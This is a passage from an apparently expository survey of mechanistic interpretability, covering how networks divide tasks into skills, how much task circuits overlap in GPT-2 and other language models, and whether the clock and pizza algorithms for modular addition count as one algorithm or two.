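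Suppose a simple function has a complexity of 1, and a composite that uses it has a complexity of 4 if the network learns it directly. If both appear equally often in the data, the simple function has four times the priority, and the network learns it first. The composite's complexity then falls, because the network can reuse the simple function. But if the composite appears five times as often, its priority is 5/4 that of the simple function, and the network should learn the composite first, without using the simple function.

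### The same functions in a different order

Minniti and colleagues tested this with hierarchical parity. Each function has its own small set of bit positions, and the parity of the bits there is its local parity. Functions at the top of the hierarchy return their local parity. Every other function has a parent and returns the NAND of the parent's answer and its own local parity. NAND gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. For example, if the parent's answer and the child's local parity are both 1, the child returns 0. A grandchild with a local parity of 1 then returns NAND(0, 1), which is 1.

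A chain of ordinary parities would reduce to one parity over all the bits, regardless of the order in which they were combined. With NAND, moving a local parity to a different level usually changes the answer. The network receives only the bits, an arbitrary label for the function, and the correct answer, so it can solve each function by any method.

NAND also makes it possible to calculate the loss expected from partial learning. If a network can compute neither input, its best prediction is a three-quarters probability that the answer is 1, which gives a loss of about 0.81 bits. If it can compute one input, the answer is certain half the time, when that input is 0, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 the rest of the time, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. In an experiment with 32 composite tasks, the loss on one task fell to about this level when the network had learned one part, and stayed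 near it for more than 10,000 steps until the network learned the other. A single prediction can thus improve in two steps if it depends on two units. The researchers note that such steps do not by themselves establish how the network represents the parts.

The most important experiment for counting mechanisms used 48 functions at two levels, with three seeds. The researchers varied how often examples of a child appeared in the training data compared with examples of its parent. When children appeared 1.1 times as often, none of the 96 children (counting each seed separately) was learned before its parent. When they appeared twice as often, 7 were, and at five times as often, 73 were.

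The target functions were the same each time, and only their frequencies changed. A network that learns parents first can build children on top of them, forming a deep skill structure. One that learns most children first has to solve them directly, forming a flat structure. A list of skills would have 48 entries in both cases, but a child's entry would refer to a different mechanism in each. In the deep structure, the child adds its local parity and a NAND to the parent's existing mechanism, while in the flat structure its own mechanism also has to handle the parent's bits.

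The evidence is stronger for the flat structure, because a network can't reuse a parent it hasn't learned. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the overall loss in two ways from the times at which the network learned each function. One reconstruction counted a child as soon as the network had learned it, and the other counted it only once the network had also learned the parent. At a ratio of five, the first had a median error of 0.070 bits and the second had a median error of 0.136 bits. At 1.1 the two reconstructions were identical, so they can't show whether the networks reused the parents. Parents involve fewer bits than children, so a network might learn them first even if it solved all 48 functions separately.

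A larger hierarchy of 60 functions gave a similar result. Frequency explained most of the differences in learning time, and each further level added only about 14 percent to learning time. Minniti and colleagues take this as a sign that depth slows learning slightly, not as proof that a network must learn parent functions first or reuse them.

If the result holds for language models, two models could perform equally well but divide their skills differently because one saw more examples of the composites. A list of one model's mechanisms might not apply to the other, even where both compute the same functions.

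### Thirteen units or twenty-two

The researchers also looked for units in a network whose parts they had not chosen. They trained a small three-layer transformer to turn digits into English number names, such as 42017 into "forty two thousand seventeen". The training data contained only 300 numbers, each with one to six digits.

For each predicted word *e* and each interval *t* between saved copies of the model, they estimated how much training lowered the loss on that word. This estimate, *P*(*e*, *t*), is the total step size times the dot product of the word's gradient and the average gradient of the training data. They calculated it separately for each layer and approximated it as

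*P*(*e*, *t*) ≈ Σ_*q* *a*<sub>*q*</sub>(*e*)·ρ<sub>*q*</sub>(*t*).

Here *a*<sub>*q*</sub>(*e*) is 1 if the word needs unit *q* and 0 if it doesn't, and ρ<sub>*q*</sub>(*t*) is how much the unit improved in interval *t*. A word can need several units, so the method, unlike Quanta Discovery from Gradients, doesn't force each prediction into one group.

The algorithm adds one unit at a time and stops when the next would explain less than a chosen share of a layer's variation. With a threshold of 3 percent it found 13 units, and with 1 percent it found 22. The researchers used the 13 units to build a working model and the 22 to study the order of learning more closely. They also wrote by hand a program that names numbers, which divides the task into 20 units. The similarity of 22 and 20 means little, since a different threshold would have given a different number and nobody matched the two sets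 of units.

The method has other problems besides the threshold. The 13 units explained 45 to 53 percent of the variation in each layer on new numbers, while 13 components without the restrictions explained 75 to 79 percent. About a fifth of the estimated effects were negative, meaning that training made a prediction worse, and the method cannot represent these. It would also merge skills that a network learns at the same pace in the same layer, such as the copying of *x*₃ and *x*₄ in the network with five weights.

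The researchers labelled each unit with the best description they could make from one or two properties of the task. Some labels are odd combinations, such as one that covers both words for single digits and any word in the name of a five-digit number. On new examples, 6 of the 13 labels reached an F1 score of at least 0.7, where 1 means that a label picks out exactly the right predictions. So a person might not recognise a unit in the historical sense as a skill.

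The model built from the 13 units predicted the same next word as the transformer 84.7 percent of the time when both were given the correct preceding words. It did worse on complete names, getting 45.7 percent right compared with the transformer's 70.3 percent, probably because one wrong word makes the whole name wrong. Deleting the four links that pass information between units lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points. The links therefore matter in the new model, but this doesn't show that the transformer contains them, and the researchers say they are not a unique circuit of the transformer.

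As the theory predicts, the algorithm's units appeared later when their estimated priority was lower. The correlation was between −0.74 and −0.78 at thresholds of 1, 3 and 5 percent. But the measure of complexity was rough, and all three sets of units came from the same training run. Nobody has yet checked whether another run would produce the same units.

Minniti and colleagues trained a model that followed the 20 units of the hand-written program, then trained an ordinary transformer to imitate that model's intermediate results. This raised the transformer's accuracy on complete names from 84.9 to 94.7 percent, and on numbers with zeros between other digits, such as 3002, from 61.7 to 89.0 percent. A division of the task can therefore help teach a network even if a network trained without help would divide it differently.

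### Skill graphs for language models

Several researchers have drawn graphs of language models' skills, in which an arrow from one skill to another means that the second depends on the first. They have to decide what counts as a skill before they examine any model, and they do this in different ways.

*Skill-it!* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a skill as a unit of behaviour with its own set of data, such that training on some of the data lowers the loss on the rest. Writing questions in Spanish and predicting the text of tax court rulings can both be skills. The paper draws an arrow from *A* to *B* if a model needs no more data to learn *B* from an equal mixture of *A* and *B* than from *B* alone.

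The graph had 97.4 percent of all possible arrows when the skills were types of instruction in one dataset, 3.9 percent when they were sources of legal texts, and 42.7 percent when they were task categories in a third dataset. The datasets differed as well as the groupings, so the grouping may not explain all of the variation. But the researchers point out that dividing data at random gives a complete graph, because every group helps with every other, and that very narrow skills can give an empty one. They look for groupings between these extremes, which excludes some bad choices of how finely to divide the data but leaves many others.

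An arrow in this graph means that training on one skill helps a model learn another, even if the second isn't built from the first. In one experiment, a model learned to predict the last digit of a sum in 32 percent fewer steps when half its training examples asked for the tens digit instead, although the last digit can be worked out without the tens digit.

Chen and colleagues also tried to recover known skills without labels. They used puzzles in which each variable is the same as the one before it or the opposite, and treated finding the first, second or later variable in the chain as separate skills. Clustering examples by their losses over ten training runs was far from reliable, identifying the correct skill 61 percent of the time, but clustering them by the similarity of their texts, as measured by language models, never exceeded 39 percent.

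Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, assume that a true set of skills exists but don't try to list it. In their theory, an unknown process picks several skills at random and produces a text that requires all of them. A model's competence at a skill is the share of multiple-choice questions it answers correctly about texts that require that skill. A complex skill is a combination of basic ones, and they measure competence at it in the same way, using texts that require every skill in the combination.

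They prove that, under these assumptions, as models get larger, competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Ten thousand skills would form more than 400 trillion combinations of four, far too many for the training data to include them all. A model competent at even a tenth of them must therefore handle some it has never seen.

This argument is about how models generalise, not how a network implements a combination of skills. Two skills belong to a complex skill because the same text needs both, whether or not one uses the other's output. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) describes a theory that arranges skills in levels, with explicit dependencies between them. A model acquires a higher skill only when it has learned all of that skill's prerequisites and at least one concept associated with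 it. These levels, too, are assumptions about language rather than findings about a network.

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, a skill is a task that the researchers wrote. They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion weights on 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model first passed 80 percent accuracy on each task. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even though they came from four families and were trained on different data. The researchers call this shared order an implicit curriculum.

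In 54 of 76 cases, a composite skill came after its parts or at the same time. In 19 cases it came before one of its parts, and in 3 it came before both. All 3 involved finding a first letter. The exceptions suggest that a model doesn't always need the parts the researchers had in mind.

The usual order is weaker evidence for composition than it may seem, because the chances of getting each step right multiply, as with five-digit answers. A model that gets each of two steps right 85 percent of the time has passed an 80 percent threshold on both, but may get the composite right only 72 percent of the time. The composite would therefore come later even if the model's two abilities had no common history. The shared order also depends on the threshold. When the researchers set it at a fixed fraction of each model's own best accuracy, the average correlation between models fell to about 0.5.

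They also predicted how accuracy on each composite would develop during training, using tasks that the model represented in similar ways. Using only simple tasks, without the other composites, increased the average error by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Composites therefore share something that simple tasks lack. Combining two operations may be a skill of its own, or composites may just all be harder.

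To find out whether a trained model uses the parts, we have to look inside it. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, did this for two-step tasks, mainly in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights. They converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible words and checked whether the answer to the first step appeared before the final answer. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite clearly appeared first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear, although the model could name the director when asked.

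Accuracy had little to do with which method the model used, so the direct method was not a sign of failure. The model used it more often in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the representation of the input roughly gives the representation of the answer. An intermediate answer could be present in a form that this conversion misses, but the researchers' interventions on the activations supported the same conclusion.

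By the criterion of shared computation, the composite for birth years therefore seems to be a mechanism of its own, while the one for Spanish opposites has at least two parts. Some tasks fit neither description. Across all tasks, 82 percent of examples had either a clear sign of the intermediate answer or almost none. But when the model had to add 100 to a number and double the result, the strength of the sign was spread much more evenly between those extremes. Classifying those predictions as direct or compositional would require another threshold.

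## Different tasks that use the same attention heads

Skills can also overlap without one building on the other, as the two composites did in some of the parity networks that Michaud and colleagues pruned. In language models, researchers often look for this overlap by finding a circuit for each of two tasks and counting the attention heads that appear in both.

### Names and colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared indirect object identification with a task called Colored Objects. A typical Colored Objects prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour the pencil is. The two tasks differ in vocabulary and grammar, but in both the model has to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

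The researchers studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads, because GPT-2 small did badly on the colour task. They found both circuits by path patching, which uses pairs of prompts with different answers. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced one head's output with its output on the other prompt, holding the other heads fixed so that the change couldn't affect the answer through them. The heads with the largest effect on the answer formed the last stage of the circuit. The researchers then looked for earlier heads that affected those heads, and worked backwards.

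The names circuit works much as it does in GPT-2 small. The colours circuit also begins by detecting a repeated word, the object in the question, and ends with mover heads, which copy the word they attend to. The circuits differ in the middle step, where the names circuit uses inhibition heads to direct the mover heads' attention away from the repeated name. The colours circuit instead uses "content gatherer" heads, which pass on which object the question is about and so direct the mover heads' attention to that object's colour.

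Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2 percent of heads at each stage and found that the two circuits contained 32 different heads in total and shared 25 of them, or 78 percent. Three of the remaining seven are content gatherers. The other four belong only to the names circuit: three inhibition heads and a "negative mover", which lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

On the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over both right and wrong colours. So the researchers forced the four names-only heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7 percent.

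The higher accuracy is not very surprising, because the researchers had to use the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer, as expected from the names circuit. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works on both kinds of prompt, although the model doesn't use it well for colours.

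### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap of 78 percent sounds high, but we need a baseline to judge it. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. If we pick 20 at random for one task and 20 for another, each head in the first set has a 20/144 chance of being in the second, so on average the sets share

20 × 20/144 ≈ 2.8 heads.

The probability that they share exactly *k* is

C(20, *k*) · C(124, 20 − *k*) / C(144, 20),

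where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. They would share seven or more less than 1 percent of the time.

Researchers usually report the overlap between two circuits as intersection over union, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For two random circuits that each contain a fraction *f* of the model's parts, this is about *f*/(2 − *f*). It is 0.07 if each circuit contains 20 of 144 heads, but 0.33 if each contains half the heads. Large circuits therefore overlap substantially even if they are unrelated.

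The names and colours circuits have 29 and 28 heads, so by chance they would share about two of GPT-2 Medium's 384. Circuit heads tend to come from particular layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance, but even if both circuits were drawn at random from the same half of the heads, they would share only about four. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the heads a model uses for sycophancy and for lying, controls for this more carefully by also using a random baseline that takes layers into account.

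Random sets of parts are a weak baseline because some parts help with nearly every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models. With their main method, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 by chance. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

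Much of this overlap came from MLP blocks. One of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, has only 28 of them, and a typical circuit contained about 20. Two random sets of 20 blocks would share about 14 by chance, so the baseline should treat heads and MLP blocks separately. Merullo and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only heads.

Unrelated tasks make a more demanding baseline than random sets. Merullo and colleagues also found a circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Only 4 of its 18 parts, or 22 percent, were in the colours circuit. The 25 heads shared by the names and colours circuits make up 86 percent of the names circuit and 89 percent of the colours circuit. These figures are higher than the earlier 78 percent because, like the 22 percent, each is a share of a single circuit. The small overlap with the year task means that GPT-2 Medium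 does not need most of the 25 shared heads for every task.

### Less overlap in other models

The result is less clear in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task's answer. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, while chance would give an overlap of about 0.1 heads in either model. Yet five of the top ten heads for names in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way on the colours, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover, although they weren't in the top ten for that task.

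*Weight Patching* (2026) reports something similar for six instruction-following tasks. The most important heads differed between tasks, but heads mostly routed information while neurons stored and acted on it. In cases like these, counting mechanisms by shared computation may give one where counting by shared parameters would give several.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Some neuroscientists think the human brain has a language network separate from the regions used for reasoning and world knowledge. If language models were organised the same way, circuits for formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, should overlap with one another but not with circuits for functional tasks, such as recalling a capital city.

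They did not find this pattern. The median overlap was 0.11 between two tasks and only slightly higher, 0.15, between two formal tasks. Overlap averaged 0.27 among three tasks: identifying indirect objects, identifying coloured objects, and tracking which box contains which item. This is consistent with Merullo and colleagues' finding that the first two tasks are related, but 0.27 is far below the 0.78 they reported.

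Hanna and colleagues used different models and a different method for finding circuits, and they counted edges, the connections between a model's parts. Their circuits contained about 0.7 to 3 percent of a model's edges, so chance would give an overlap of at most about 0.015. An overlap of 0.11 is therefore low but well above chance. When they counted whole heads and MLP blocks instead, circuits contained about a quarter of these, and chance would give an overlap of 0.14.

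### Heads, edges and features

Suppose head A sends its output to head B in one task and to head C in another. The two circuits share one of three heads, an overlap of 0.33, but no edges, so their edge overlap is 0. Overlap measured by features can also differ from overlap measured by heads, because a head's output can contain many features and two tasks may depend on different ones.

Li and Subramani measured what happens as the unit gets smaller. For each example, they selected the most important 10 percent of parts, then built a task's circuit from the parts selected in at least half of its examples. These are their results for one model, Gemma 2 2B:

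| Unit | Share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit rather than another's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Dictionary features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Circuits for different tasks are much easier to tell apart at the level of neurons and features than at the level of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. But at this finer level, circuits also differ between examples of the same task, so there is hardly a single circuit for "addition" to compare with another task's. Low overlap between two tasks is weaker evidence that they use different mechanisms if prompts within each task also share few neurons or features.

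The overlap between tasks also depends on the inclusion threshold. With a second method for scoring parts, the average overlap was about 0.38 when a part had to matter in half of a task's examples, and nearly 0 when it had to matter in all of them. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between different tasks under the first method.

The measured overlap between two sets of attention heads can depend on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares the top ten heads in two versions of a model. Many heads had equal scores, and choosing among those at random reduced the overlap from 0.666 to about 0.028.

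Other rules for selecting heads make low overlap between tasks more likely. *CASS* (2026) ranks heads by how much more they contribute to a task than they do on average across tasks, and finds that the top 20 percent differ considerably between many pairs of tasks. But a head that contributes equally to every task can't rank highly under this rule, however important it is.

We could avoid the threshold by comparing the importance of every head, as *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) does for related arithmetic tasks in a small transformer. The researchers replaced the output of each of 36 heads with an average and measured how much accuracy fell on each task. They then averaged the difference between two tasks' scores across all the heads. This uses more information than a threshold does, but two tasks can look similar simply because most heads matter for neither.

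Another approach is to run one task's circuit on the other task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) did this in GPT-2 small in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, ablating everything outside the circuit. The circuit for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had an overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for naming the country of a capital city. The category circuit recovered 61 percent of the capital circuit's performance on capitals, but the capital circuit recovered only 20 percent of the category circuit's performance on categories. The category circuit is much larger, which probably explains part of this difference. An overlap figure can't show the difference because it is the same in both directions.

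In the 2025 study of ten tasks, this test also produced a different result from measuring overlap. Circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, so formal skills may have more in common than the number of edges they share suggests.

### Three readings of a shared head

Even if a head clearly belongs to two circuits, there are at least three ways to interpret it:

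- One general mechanism has two uses, and only the inputs differ.
- Two mechanisms occupy one part, because the head does unrelated things on different inputs.
- The head belongs to a shared subroutine, a step that both tasks need, while other steps differ.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) describe a good candidate for a general mechanism in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a fixed length and found three heads in one layer whose combined output grows as the end approaches. They then searched unlabelled text for places where the layer's attention output resembled its output near the end of a sentence. These included the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. The heads compare position with length along matching curves, much like the heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for line breaks.

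This search partly avoids the need to choose behaviours in advance, because the researchers chose only the first one. But they picked the examples by hand from those a language model labelled, and they did not ablate the heads to check that each of these behaviours depends on them.

There is also evidence that one head can contain two mechanisms. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that both continues sequences, such as "First" to "Second", and completes acronyms. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two tasks, based on the unrelated features that each head helps to produce. Some computations are also spread over several heads, so a single head can be too small a unit.

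Models may pack several tasks into one head partly because they have too few heads. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies small attention models that learn several regression tasks at once. When a model had three heads for two tasks, one head contributed negatively to the first task and positively to the second. When models had enough heads, each task used separate ones. Having more heads might help explain why the names and colours tasks share fewer of their top heads in larger GPT-2 models, although Merullo and colleagues suggest the reason is that larger models have more paths through them.

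Ablating the shared head can't distinguish the three readings, because both tasks should suffer under all of them. Comparing the head's outputs helps a little. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that instructions and worked examples for the same task share 73 percent of their task-related heads, and that these heads produce the same outputs. Heads that serve different tasks often produce different outputs. But different outputs need not mean different mechanisms, since a mover head produces "Mary" in one prompt and "blue" in another by the same operation.

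A better experiment would move a signal from one task into the other. Dunefsky and colleagues did something close to this using prompts made of random strings of equal length. They replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model then predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. But both prompts involved the same task. Researchers could instead take the length signal from a request for a 12-word sentence and insert it into the prompt with strings. Because the two tasks represent length in similar ways, researchers could predict where the string should end. If it ended there, the heads would be doing the same thing in both tasks. If the signal had no effect, or an unrelated one, the heads would be more likely to contain two mechanisms.

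The tasks should also have different kinds of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that two of its tasks end in "yes" or "no", so heads that work for both may only be helping to produce that kind of answer.

To distinguish a general mechanism from a shared subroutine, researchers have to test the parts that the tasks don't share. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy on the colours task fell to 35 percent, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Path patching did not find the content gatherers among the important heads for the names task, but removing them during that task would be a more direct check. If the model could still do the names task without them, a shared subroutine would be the best description. A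 list of mechanisms would then need four entries for these two tasks: detecting a repeated word, copying a word, and two ways of choosing which word to copy.

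## Modular addition: one algorithm or two

To say that two circuits share a step such as copying a word, we need to know when two computations are the same. Modular addition is a good test case because the task is simple and researchers have studied in detail how small networks do it. They still disagree about whether those networks use one algorithm or two.

Adding modulo *p* means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. On a clock face *p* is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers usually choose a prime for *p*, often 59. With *p* = 59, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 58 and has to output their sum modulo 59.

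### Adding angles

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a small transformer adds numbers modulo *p*, using what was later called the clock algorithm. The algorithm places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. If *p* is 7, each step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. To compute 4 + 5, the network adds 205.7° and 257.1° to get 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, or two steps. The answer is therefore 2, the remainder when we divide 9 by 7.

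The network represents each number *t* by the coordinates (cos θ<sub>*t*</sub>, sin θ<sub>*t*</sub>), where θ<sub>*t*</sub> = 2π*kt*/*p*. The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. At frequency 1 the numbers lie in their usual order, and at other frequencies consecutive numbers are *k* places apart. To add two angles, the network can use the identities

cos(θ<sub>*a*</sub> + θ<sub>*b*</sub>) = cos θ<sub>*a*</sub> cos θ<sub>*b*</sub> − sin θ<sub>*a*</sub> sin θ<sub>*b*</sub>,

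sin(θ<sub>*a*</sub> + θ<sub>*b*</sub>) = sin θ<sub>*a*</sub> cos θ<sub>*b*</sub> + cos θ<sub>*a*</sub> sin θ<sub>*b*</sub>.

The network gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(θ<sub>*a*</sub> + θ<sub>*b*</sub> − θ<sub>*c*</sub>), which is highest for the correct answer. Computing this score requires multiplying coordinates of *a* by coordinates of *b*, which attention can do.

### Averaging positions

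Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a transformer with constant attention weights, so it could not use attention to multiply. It still learned the task perfectly. They concluded that it uses a different method, the pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions.

The line from the centre of the circle through the midpoint has half the angle of the sum, so doubling its angle gives the answer. For 4 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at 231.4°, and doubling this gives 462.9° again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The region closer to that line than to any other sum's line is shaped like two opposite slices of a pizza.

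A network can double an angle approximately without multiplying. If the midpoint has coordinates (*x*, *y*), distance *r* from the centre and angle *t*, then

|*x*| − |*y*| = *r*(|cos *t*| − |sin *t*|) ≈ *r* cos 2*t*.

The same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives *r* sin 2*t*, and an MLP can easily compute absolute values. The distance *r* equals |cos((θ<sub>*a*</sub> − θ<sub>*b*</sub>)/2)|, so the pizza score for *c* is

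|cos((θ<sub>*a*</sub> − θ<sub>*b*</sub>)/2)| · cos(θ<sub>*a*</sub> + θ<sub>*b*</sub> − θ<sub>*c*</sub>).

The clock score is the same without the first factor. These are the scores for the correct answer on the four pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7:

| Pair | Angle of the midpoint | Pizza score | Clock score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 51.4° | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 + 5 | 231.4° | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 1 |
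| 3 + 6 | 231.4° | 0.22 | 1 |

The numbers 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is near the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. With three circles it was 91.4 percent, while a clock network with three circles was 100 percent accurate.

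### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to classify networks automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how the score for an answer *c* responds to small changes in the vectors for the two inputs, *a* and *b*. They computed the gradient of the score with respect to each vector, then averaged the cosine between the two gradients over many combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the vectors, so the gradients are identical and the cosine is 1. In the clock algorithm the gradients generally differ, because the effect of changing *a* depends on *b*.

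Distance irrelevance measures how little the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. It is the average standard deviation of these scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by their standard deviation over all pairs. A low value suggests the pizza algorithm, in which the difference determines the score.

The network with constant attention had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37 percent and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 33.36 percent and 0.85 for an ordinary transformer. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the clock formula explained 75 percent. These results are strong evidence that the two networks respond differently to their inputs, even though both solve the task perfectly.

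The researchers then trained networks with different mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, networks shifted continuously from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, though wider networks needed a larger share. This suggests that some networks combine the two, perhaps using the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Only about 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles clearly enough to pass the threshold, so most fell outside this classification.

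### A common template

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem lets us solve a problem modulo 91 by solving it modulo 7 and modulo 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7, it must be one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 after division by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10. A prime modulus has no such factors, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with sets of answers that are close together on a circle.

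Suppose the correct answer is 2 modulo 7. On a circle with frequency 1, the score cos(θ<sub>2</sub> − θ<sub>*c*</sub>) is positive only for 1, 2 and 3. With frequency 2, it is positive only for 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both sets. Adding the scores from both circles also widens the correct answer's lead over the next best, from 0.38 with the first circle alone to 1.60.

This description predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network modulo *n* uses *m* random frequencies, and

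*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the correct answer leads every other by more than δ*m*. For *n* = 59, five frequencies are enough to give a 90 percent chance of a lead of more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. For *n* = 590, seven are enough. When they trained networks with different moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of *n*, in the clock and pizza architectures as well as in networks without attention.

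They also found that a sum of two waves, one depending on *a* and the other on *b*, describes most first-layer neurons well in all these architectures. Replacing the neurons of simple networks with such waves did not reduce accuracy. Later transformer layers also needed waves that depend directly on *a* + *b*.

Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable vectors for the numbers fit less neatly, because they use about *n*/2 frequencies, far more than the logarithm of *n*. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or making the vectors trainable greatly reduces this number, but they don't know why. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) treats this difference in the number of frequencies as a major reason to say that a transformer and a simpler network learned different algorithms.

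### Whether the clock exists

McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of points that programmers can implement in several ways. On this view, the clock and the pizza could still be very different implementations of the same template. A follow-up by many of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and argues that the clock does not occur naturally in the networks Zhong and colleagues studied.

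Researchers downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the inputs to first-layer MLP neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, two directions captured more than 99 percent of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc. The pizza algorithm should produce a disc, because midpoints fall inside the circle, whereas the clock algorithm adds angles and should produce only the circle. A network that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a flattened torus, so the researchers count the two shapes as versions of one solution.

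This is good evidence against a sharp division between the clock and the pizza, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of network compute in the same way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also applied the two older measurements to hundreds of networks. The clock and pizza architectures were 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity, which the researchers describe in their table as a very strong difference. The most different architectures were about 1.35 apart. The clock and pizza architectures were much closer in distance irrelevance, at 0.21, and neither measurement separated every network. Some neurons in the clock architecture also contained a wave that depends on *a* + *b*, as we would expect if attention were doing some multiplication.

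The evidence therefore seems to favour a difference of degree, in which ordinary attention adds some multiplication to a computation that otherwise resembles the pizza. Later papers have not settled how many algorithms there are. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites the clock and the pizza as evidence that several algorithms can solve one task, but also cites the argument that all known addition algorithms belong to one framework.

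### What each level predicts

The number of algorithms depends on the level of description, and each level predicts something different.

| Level of description | How many algorithms | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | One | The answer to every sum |
| Approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem | One | How the number of frequencies grows with the modulus |
| Shape of the first-layer representation | One or two, depending on whether a flattened torus counts separately | How many directions are needed to describe neurons of one frequency |
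| Clock or pizza | Two, with mixtures between them | Which sums fail when circles are removed, and how scores respond to changing one input |
| Exact frequencies and weights | Nearly one per network | What happens when a particular neuron is removed |

Someone who wants to simplify a network by removing circles should count the clock and the pizza as two algorithms, because removing circles affects them differently. For someone choosing how large a network to train for a new modulus, the number of frequencies probably matters more than this distinction.

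### Addition in language models

Small networks trained on a single task tend to use regular methods, but researchers disagree about whether language models use any general method for ordinary addition.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that many neurons, each applying simple heuristics, together produce most of the correct answers without carrying out the steps of a general algorithm. They call this a "bag of heuristics". They found a small set of important neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and raise the scores of matching answers. One neuron, for example, most strongly promotes the answers "5", "005" and "05", and they assigned it two heuristics, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for results matching 005.

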